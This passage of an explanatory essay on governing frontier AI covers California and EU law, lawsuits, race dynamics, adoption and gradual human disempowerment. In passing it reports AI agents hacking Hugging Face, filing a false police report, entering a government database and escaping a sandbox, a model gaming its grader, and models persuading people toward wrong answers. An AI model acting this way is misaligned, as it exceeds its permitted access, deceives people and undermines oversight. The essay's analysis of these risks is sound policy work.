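California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not give the state power to block a release or halt a training run.

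The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that has trained one must meet the law's general duties. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, but this requirement may not cover some of the models McCandlish described, even though they were among the most capable in the world.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ calculations. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries large-scale risks, which its maker must assess and reduce. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require its maker to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the maker up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It can therefore stop a model from being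 sold in Europe, but it has little power over one that an American company trains and uses only in the United States.

Most of these rules rely on companies to report on themselves. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed the first American requirement for independent safety audits, which the governor announced plans to sign. Faegre Drinker contrasts this with the self-reporting in California and New York. A federal executive order of 2 June invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release, but does not require it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September, calls for outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or penalties, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

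### Investigators, plaintiffs and assessors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can use a subpoena to make a company hand over evidence it would prefer to keep private, but not to halt a training run. To change how a company behaves, the FTC would have to show that the company had broken consumer protection law, which was not written to address runaway AI.

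Four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems the companies had that day. The groups also want to bar the companies from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable AI on its own. They argue that the companies are violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press).

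Their complaint opens with the July hack by OpenAI's agents, which the groups say OpenAI took days to discover. It also describes an AI agent sending a false report to the Philadelphia police and another getting into an Australian government health database. If the groups won everything they asked for, the judge's order would be the strongest control point anyone has used on AI. But it would bind only five developers, and their competitors in China could continue. The groups also have to persuade a judge to apply a law about business practices to the risk of human extinction, which seems unlikely.

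Outside assessors work inside the firms but cannot compel them to do anything. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for delays.

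An assessor who finds something alarming can tell the firm and, within those limits, the public. That could help a great deal, because regulators and judges can't act on dangers they haven't heard of. But assessors lose their access when the agreement ends, and redactions have already kept much of METR's October evidence from outsiders.

### Why the makers carry on

Unlike an alien invasion, AI is profitable for many people on Earth. Investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company went public in November 2026. Governments want the military and economic advantages of AI. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

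Even a chief executive who is frightened by the technology may see no point in stopping alone. Stuart Russell's account of one who feared that competitors would overtake the company is second-hand, but OpenAI has made a similar argument openly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause that would include rival companies at a staff meeting in September, though agreement may be hard to reach. Two days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

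A simple game shows how people can believe they would all be better off pausing and still race. Suppose two firms can each race or pause. If both pause, each gets a benefit of 6. If both race, each gets 3, because the race is dangerous and expensive. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival pauses and 3 instead of nothing if the rival races. So both race, and each gets 3 instead of 6.

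A penalty can change this. If a firm loses 5 for racing, racing alone brings it 5 instead of 10, which is less than the 6 from a joint pause. Racing when its rival also races brings a loss of 2, which is worse than the 0 from pausing, so both firms do better by pausing. But if an inspector catches only half of those who race, the expected penalty falls to 2.5, racing alone is worth 7.5, and a firm is tempted to race again. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can check which firms are racing.

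Firms do sometimes pause work unilaterally. In September, after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, OpenAI suspended work on training and testing its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) reported this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, citing a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Outsiders can't tell how much the pause set OpenAI back. The company was short of computing power that month and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Still, the pause is some evidence that competition makes caution harder but not impossible.

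States are in a similar position. Swenson reported that President Trump, who wants the United States to stay ahead of China, has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Using a control point can also speed up the race between countries. After the June suspension, some European politicians called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. *Fable's Return and Fallout* likewise argues that countries that see America cut off access have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models. Cutting off access to one company's model may therefore leave a government with more makers to watch.

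### Reagan's alien threat

On 21 September 1987, President Ronald Reagan told the United Nations that he occasionally thought how quickly the world's differences would vanish if an alien threat appeared (Hammons, 2015, *Reagan's 1987 UN speech on 'alien threat' resonates now*). He had already made the same point privately to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. He recalled that conversation in a December 1985 speech (Reagan Foundation, 1985), adding that he didn't suppose they could wait for some alien race to come down.

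Nobody has been able to test Reagan's prediction, but it might hold because one country's defences against an invasion would help the others. If France built a missile that could hit the alien fleet, Russia would be safer too. With AI, each government hopes to gain from being ahead, and each one's progress makes the others more nervous. So even if people became as frightened of AI as they would be of an invasion, their governments might race harder instead of uniting as Reagan imagined.

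Whether they race or pause should depend partly on whether they expect to control what they build. Suppose, in the game above, that a firm or country racing alone might lose control of its AI and gain nothing. If the chance of that is more than 40 per cent, racing alone is worth less than the 6 each side gets from a joint pause, so neither wants to break the pause. But each would still rather race than be the only one to pause. So fear of losing control could hold an agreement together, but the two sides would first have to trust each other enough to make one.

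Reagan's next lines fit AI much better. As 92.9 NIN's *Ronald Reagan 1987* quotes them, he asked whether an alien force was not "already among us", meaning war and the threat of war. People had created that danger, and some hoped to gain from it. Less than three months later, in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Both countries destroyed a whole class of missiles and let the other side's inspectors watch. So rivals can agree about a danger they created without an alien threat, at least when they can count what they are giving up, but it is much harder to count what an AI model can do.

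### Limits that rivals could share

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

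They favour perplexity as the measure, a score for how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as accepting that OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. According to 机器之心, the figures cover three models that Anthropic had not released, and the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Kaplan argued that a limit on this measure would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the score does not measure. This last objection is serious because o3 followed its grader much more after such training.

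In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. The paper compared models with published weights that were equally good at predicting text but came out at different times. Later models scored higher on Epoch AI's index, and the scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores among all models with published weights, with a plausible range from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, which have been gaining about 14 points a year, a strict cap would still leave them gaining about 7. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over so neatly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover. But halving the speed would double the time available for safety work.

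The proposal has a larger gap than its choice of measure. As Constantin pointed out, the post sets no initial limit, provides no one to check compliance, and includes no penalty for violations. Without these, each company faces the same temptation as in the game without a penalty. The nonprofit groups' lawsuit could lead to a court order, enforced by a judge with penalties, but the judge would need a way to tell whether a new system was more capable than the best one of 12 November, and the companies don't agree on a measure.

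Two competing companies have each published figures they had long kept secret, and both say they want limits. An invaded planet could not expect as much from an alien fleet, but so far these steps do not commit either company to stopping at any point.

### Known makers who cannot recall their models

The makers of open-weight models are as easy to find as OpenAI, and courts can still hold them responsible, but they can have little control over a model after release. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model when the order came on 12 June, Anthropic could have taken down its own copy that evening, but everyone who had downloaded the model in the previous three days would still have had it. They could also have trained away its safeguards, and Anthropic would have had no customer records to find them with.

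The last dependable control point for an open model is the decision to publish it. Authorities would still have some control afterwards, because the largest models need powerful computers and cloud companies could refuse to run a banned one. That would stop an honest business but probably not a government or a criminal group with its own machines. Publication also makes responsibility harder to assign. If somebody alters a model and uses it for an attack, the maker will blame that person, who may be impossible to find.

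Open weights prevent a single company or government from switching off a tool that people rely on. The Europeans who complained about a kill switch would have had less to fear from a model they could run themselves. But open weights also prevent justified shutdowns, so releasing them makes much more sense for a model that can do only limited harm.

Open models also limit what authorities can achieve through control points on closed models. If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model a year before it appears in an open one, the authorities can withdraw it only during that year. They can also use the time to repair software or stock up on vaccines.

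### When an address helps

Knowing who made an AI reduces the danger most when someone outside the firm learns of a problem while the firm can still withdraw the model. In June the government could act within hours, but it may have acted on poor evidence. In July, if the nonprofit groups are right, OpenAI itself didn't know for days what its agents had done, so no regulator could have ordered it to stop them. Assessors inside the firms and compulsory incident reports could make existing powers much more useful, because regulators would learn of problems sooner.

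A stop also has to apply to competitors. If one company pauses and another takes its customers and staff, the world has the same models a few months later, perhaps from a less careful maker. A verified limit on all the leading firms would remove most of the penalty for being careful. Until such a limit exists, the makers' incentives are a danger that an alien fleet would not bring, since people under attack would have no reason to help the fleet arrive sooner.

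## AI inside the economy: time to adapt, knowledge of people and dependence

Office workers, doctors and programmers already use today's AI models while companies build stronger ones, so people have some time to get used to AI and learn its faults. Nobody would have had that experience with the aliens before they landed. Meanwhile, companies are training their models on a great deal of information about people, and customers are coming to rely on systems that they may one day want to switch off.

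### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool and that its effects, however large, will come slowly. They object to treating AI like "a separate species", so their view is close to the opposite of the alien-arrival comparison.

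"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process that spreads its use. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention) that a company builds into a legal research tool (innovation). Diffusion happens when large numbers of law firms start using the tool.

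Each stage has its own delays. Products lag behind methods because software that does well in tests can still fail at work. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that someone had already spotted the problem.

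Unreliable products then put customers off. In his lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compared two AI agents that both score 70 per cent. One always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, so a business can safely give it those tasks. The other might fail at any task 30 per cent of the time, so somebody has to check everything it does. His team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

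Reorganising work takes longest. Factory owners needed about 40 years to reorganise around electricity, because most of the gains came from new layouts and working methods rather than from putting an electric motor in an old building. Software firms have adopted AI much faster, but Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for the result. At that share, a 90-day project would still take 63 days if AI made coding ten times as fast, and 60 days if coding were instant. These figures hold only if AI doesn't speed up the other two-thirds.

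Narayanan and Kapoor updated their position in November 2026, when they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They now put more weight on reforming institutions. For example, they accept the common objection that AI won't cure most diseases soon because clinical trials take years, but they ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster. They also think the time gained by slowing change can be valuable, unless people use it only to protect existing arrangements.

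### How far AI has spread

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the estimates measure different things. The consultancy McKinsey asks people whether their organisation uses AI regularly, while the finance company Ramp counts the businesses in its data that paid for an AI product in a given month. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Willison (2026) breaks the Census answers down by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the total. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) provide a fourth estimate in *Firm Data on AI*, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

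| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% | Benaich |
| Firms that actively use AI, four countries | early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| US firms with 250 or more employees that used AI in the last two weeks | to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
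| All US businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |

The Census total rose by about 7 points in eleven months, from 17.3 per cent in November 2025. At that rate, every American business would use AI in a little over nine years. Older Census figures are much lower, partly because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods and services. Since 19 October it has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, to comply with an executive order, and this may make the next figures harder to compare.

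Most of this use is still shallow. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7 per cent of businesses told the Census between November 2025 and February 2026 that AI had not changed the size of their workforce.

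Narayanan and Kapoor warned against mistaking access for use. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they pointed out that OpenAI can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. Yet almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. The surveys fit their account well so far, but those about jobs and productivity ended before the strongest models of 2026 came out. An agent that can finish a day's work alone may also be easier to fit into a business than a chatbot.

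Slow diffusion delays disruption, but it also delays learning, because people find out how AI fails mostly by using it. A hospital that first tries AI in 2031 will have had five more years to prepare than one that started in 2026, but it will begin with no more experience. People also don't get the gradual introduction they had to the internet, which was slow and expensive at first and had few websites. New AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

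### Firms that don't have to wait

AI companies can skip most of this process. A company that uses its own model for research needs no sales team or regulator's approval, and its staff are among the most eager early adopters. It could build a much stronger model while law firms were still learning to use an old one. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that slow adoption elsewhere isn't holding the leading companies back.

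Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first even if it is not a normal technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that people cannot treat AI as normal if it advances as far as he expects. In October he told economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund to expect significant, rapid change, and he reprinted the lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). His company benefits when people believe this, but he also sees evidence that is not available to outsiders.

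Narayanan answered in Seoul that "self-improvement" can mean very different things. It can mean a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the good ones, which is nothing new, or AI that replaces the creativity of the world's AI researchers, which would be new. He expects AI to do much better at the first kind of work because a computer can check the results. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier agents produced when they did open-ended AI research. Narayanan added that even a superintelligence would have to test its drugs on thousands of patients, which can take 10 to 15 years.

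The point about trials is convincing for AI's benefits but much less so for its harms. Attackers don't have to put a computer attack through a trial before using it, as drug makers do with a new medicine. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without Hugging Face having to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor know that slow diffusion doesn't settle whether AI is safe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they base their argument about jobs on the speed of diffusion but their argument about misuse on resilience, meaning defences spread across society that don't depend on a single chokepoint. Someone can consistently believe that AI will take decades to change most workplaces and that it could cause a catastrophe well before then.

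### Rosenberg's paradox

Louis Rosenberg thinks AI's place in human society is a reason to fear it more. In a second essay for VentureBeat, from 2023, he asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien ship five to ten years away. The whole world would prepare, probably together. He says an AI built on Earth is arguably more dangerous because companies are teaching it to speak human languages, write computer code, work with human networks, read emotions and predict reactions. Aliens would presumably lack most of this knowledge. Yet people fear the AI less because they meet it as a friendly assistant. Rosenberg calls this the Arrival Mind Paradox.

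Rosenberg worried that an AI could persuade people as a good salesperson does, by chatting with them, listening to their objections and answering them one by one. It could do this with millions of people at once, knowing each person's hobbies, politics and education. Meta had just announced chatbots based on celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Paris Hilton, and Rosenberg thought people would trust such characters too easily. A superintelligence would then not need weapons, because it could steer people through assistants they already relied on.

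Experiments support part of this. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online with either a person or the model. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, it was about as persuasive as they were.

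*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring the argument to the listener had a smaller effect. The most persuasive models persuaded people mainly by producing a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. So Rosenberg seems right to worry about conversational AI, but a maker's decision to train a model for persuasion may matter more than how much the model knows about each user.

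Persuading people to change an opinion is easier than persuading them to harm themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with a quiz that paid people for correct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering quiz-takers towards right answers, and also towards wrong ones, which reduced their earnings. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the human persuaders were not trained experts and the sums were small. All three experiments also used models from early 2025 or before and fairly short conversations. A person who has confided in the same assistant for years might be easier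 to influence, or might have learned when to ignore it.

People can also study and change AI in ways they could not study or change aliens on a distant ship. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times with small changes, examine its internal numbers and retrain it. Rosenberg argued in his earlier essay for VentureBeat that training on human data will teach AI "to know humans, not to be human". That is partly right, since a model can describe honesty well and still lie. But Anthropic's training of models on its constitution and on stories about admirable AIs showed that knowledge of human ideals can also affect conduct. Developers have had mixed success using the knowledge of humans that Rosenberg fears to make models behave better.

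No one can say whether AI is more dangerous than aliens, because aliens able to cross space might not need to know anything about people to defeat them. The paradox's other claim, that AI frightens people less, was easier to believe in 2023. By July 2026, Narayanan was warning AI researchers about a political backlash that had already begun. But people can fear AI in general and still trust the assistant they talk to every day, as some of the users who begged OpenAI to keep GPT-4o may well have done.

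### Harari's immigrants

In January 2026, Harari offered a different comparison, with immigration, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told leaders that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis involving "millions of AIs" that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He said they would be useful as doctors, teachers and even border guards who keep out human immigrants. But he thought the usual complaints about immigrants, whether or not they were fair to humans, would "definitely be true" of AI. The AIs would take jobs, change the culture and have doubtful loyalties, probably to a company or government in the United States or China.

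Harari then asked the leaders whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and sue in court. The law already treats companies as persons, along with some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but humans make the decisions in all these cases. An AI could soon run a company by itself, and if one country allowed this, others would have to decide whether to let such companies in. Harari thinks they should decide now, because it is already about ten years too late to object to bots acting like persons on social media.

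The comparison with immigrants fits AI better than his 2023 comparison with aliens. Immigrants arrive over time, live among their hosts and do useful work, and the host country can set conditions. The comparison also makes AI sound like a problem parliaments can address, for example by voting on legal personhood, whereas they couldn't stop an alien invasion by voting.

Harari's comparison of AI to immigrants still treats AI as foreign, which is only half true. Human immigrants had lives, families and interests of their own before they set out, while a model has no home country and comes from a company that can copy, alter or delete it. For Americans, many of these models are made at home. Immigrants can also become loyal to their new country over time, whereas a model that runs on servers abroad stays under the control of its maker, which can change its behavior overnight. The loyalty that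 matters is therefore that of the company and of the government that can give it orders. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models is roughly what Harari told other countries to worry about.

Narayanan thinks letting AI own and run companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were well aligned. He argues that people who treat this future as inevitable and rely on alignment to make it safe are giving up too early. He and Harari disagree about how quickly AI will change society, but both want governments to decide which roles AI may have before companies give it those roles.

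### The cost of switching off

An organisation depends on an AI system to the extent that losing the system would leave the organisation worse off than if it had never used it. Dependence can develop even if the AI never improves. Managers book more work because the AI frees up time, experienced staff leave, and new staff never learn to do the job unaided. Other software comes to rely on the AI's output. Each step saves money at the time but makes it harder to go back to working without the AI.

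American doctors have told their medical association that they use AI to transcribe dictation, and 27.6 per cent of US health care businesses used AI of some kind in autumn 2026. In an example with assumed numbers, a hospital has 200 doctors who work eight hours a day, five days a week. Each doctor spends 24 minutes treating a patient and 8 minutes writing up the notes, and so sees 15 patients a day. If AI cuts the time for notes to 2 minutes, each doctor can see 18 patients a day.

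In the first month, the hospital still books 15 patients a day per doctor, and they go home an hour and a half early. If the AI fails for a week, the doctors work full days again and nobody misses an appointment.

By the fourth year the hospital books 18 patients a day for each doctor. Without the AI, an experienced doctor can again see only 15 and must cancel 3. But half the doctors joined after the AI was introduced and have hardly ever written their own notes. They need 12 minutes per note, so they can see only 13 patients a day and must cancel 5. Over a week without the AI, the hospital cancels 4,000 of its 18,000 appointments. If every doctor then sees one extra patient a day, clearing the backlog takes four weeks. A week without the AI now does far more damage than it would have in the first month, even though the AI has not improved.

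Suppose instead that the AI kept working, but somebody discovered it was putting a wrong dose into one note in 10,000. In the first month, the hospital could switch it off at once, and staff would work some longer days. In the fourth year, the manager would have to weigh about two wrong doses a week, some of which a pharmacist would catch, against 4,000 cancelled appointments, some of them for seriously ill patients. Knowingly leaving a faulty system on might then be the right decision. A government deciding whether to order the maker to withdraw the model would face the same choice for every hospital at once, and after a withdrawal patients could not go to another hospital nearby instead.

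This makes the shutdown of June 2026 a poor guide to later ones. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* cites it as evidence that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern them. But the public had had Claude Fable 5 for only three days when the order came, so few firms could have reorganised around it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. After four years of use, officials could write such an order just as quickly, but they would have much stronger reasons not to send it.

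Keeping people in charge doesn't remove the problem. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting. But when the crane breaks down, the operator can't carry the steel beams up by hand. A software firm could end up in the same position if its engineers spent years approving code they no longer understood well enough to repair.

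Organisations can limit their dependence if they start early. The hospital could have its doctors work without AI for one day a month to keep them in practice. In a month with 20 working days, each doctor would lose 3 appointments out of 360, less than 1 per cent. The hospital could also keep a contract with a second supplier, though this helps only if the two suppliers use different underlying models. For now, such precautions cause little disruption, because people who use AI for an hour and a half a week can mostly still do their jobs without it. But a hospital that skips the practice days can treat slightly more patients every month, so managers under pressure to cut waiting lists have a reason to drop them.

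## Losing human influence without an attack

A hospital can come to depend on an AI system without anyone there choosing that. Some researchers think whole societies could lose control of their future in a similar way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They use the term for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of tasks and decisions to AI.

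Unlike an alien invasion, gradual disempowerment has no attacker to fight and no particular date when it happens. For example, a firm might replace its accountants with AI because a competitor did, and a ministry might let AI draft its regulations because that is faster. Each decision may be sensible, and the AI may do exactly what its users ask.

### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible but more important influence, because institutions can't run without them. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions and soldiers to defend it. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot at their neighbours. Rulers therefore have a practical reason to keep people educated and reasonably content, whether or not they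 care about them.

From there the argument runs as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at nearly all work, including management, art and administration.
2. Firms and governments that keep people in these jobs fall behind those that don't, so most of them switch to AI.
3. Institutions then need people less. Strikes and boycotts lose their force, and rulers have less reason to look after the population.
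4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI pursues those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The economy, culture and the state drift away from what people want, and each makes the others drift further, until people can no longer command resources or influence decisions.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of the country's output pays for labour. If AI takes over the work, people lose the wages they buy things with, though they could still get richer for a while. In an invented example, an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's spending grows from 70 to 140. They can buy twice as much, but their spending has dropped from 70 to 14 per cent of the economy, and most firms now have more important customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It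 would become absolute if automated firms outbid people for land and energy, so that people struggled to pay for food and housing.

Culture has depended on people too. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI weakens this limit because it can write, pass on and read material without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations online, later models learned from them, and a few lines of text could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

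### A state that lives on automated firms

The state is the easiest case to put into numbers, though all the figures here are invented. A government collects 100 billion a year, 80 billion from people's work and spending and 20 billion from automated firms. Twenty years later it collects 200 billion, of which 20 billion comes from people. Its universities cost 5 billion a year throughout, and without them the revenue from people would be a tenth lower.

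| Billions | Year 0 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's work and spending | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from automated firms | 20 | 180 |
| Yearly revenue lost by closing the universities | 8 | 2 |
| Yearly gain or loss from closing them | −3 | +3 |
| Revenue lost if half of all workers strike for a month | 3.3 | 0.8 |

In year 0, closing the universities would cost the government 3 billion a year. In year 20, it would save 3 billion a year, even though the universities are just as good. A month-long strike would cost 3.3 per cent of yearly revenue in year 0 but only 0.4 per cent in year 20. The government may still keep the universities open because voters like them, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

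The automated firms now supply nine-tenths of the revenue, so ministers listen when they ask for looser rules on replacing staff. The firms can also pay for advertising that presents human workers as slow and wasteful. If this persuades voters, more people lose their jobs and the state depends on the firms even more.

Parliament might respond by paying everyone an income out of the firms' taxes. That would prevent poverty, but people would depend on a state that needs little from them. If the payments were 100 billion a year, the government could save 10 billion by cutting them by a tenth, while a strike against the cut would cost it less than 1 billion. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the remedy for lost economic influence works only if people keep their political influence.

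Their real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens' work and tend to be less accountable to those citizens. Norway is an exception, with large oil revenues and a healthy democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in how the state is funded. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the police, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody's work.

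The argument also assumes that institutions already serve people fairly well. An essay on the *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that if they don't, people may lack the means of correction that Kulveit and colleagues want to protect. AI would then take less influence away from people, but they would also have fewer means to resist.

### Many harms and then a shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow danger. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many moderate harms from AI could weaken society over years until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

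Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack that uses AI cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust the news or the authorities, so they can't agree on what has happened, and governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout after a few very bad weeks.

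Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work better than ever but no longer serve people, and this can happen without a shock. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions deteriorate until they break. The first danger could end in a rich, orderly world in which people have no say, and the second in ruins. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the first ending more precisely. Survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and they could still be numerous and prosperous. A country can prepare for a blackout with spare generators and reliable news services, but these would not give bargaining power to workers who are no longer needed.

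Kasirzadeh makes a good case that a disaster could be worldwide, but a weaker one that society could not recover. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Those connections could spread a collapse to every country, but they don't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Most economies were growing again within a year or two of the first COVID-19 lockdowns.

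### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts assume a population that watches all this happen and does nothing. Such a population would be unusual. The accounts include feedback that increases the danger, as when layoffs lead to lobbying, which leads to more layoffs. They leave out feedback that reduces it, as when layoffs bring to power a party that slows them by taxing automation. They also contain little about organised movements or open conflict, which have accompanied many large technological changes.

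A single worldwide slide into human powerlessness seems unlikely to Jedlička, who expects some people to side with the AI industry because their income or affections depend on it, and others to organise against it. The balance between them will differ from country to country. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's government controls both companies and public debate, and the United States leaves more to the market. Earlier revolts against machines didn't last long. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's protesters may have better chances because many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

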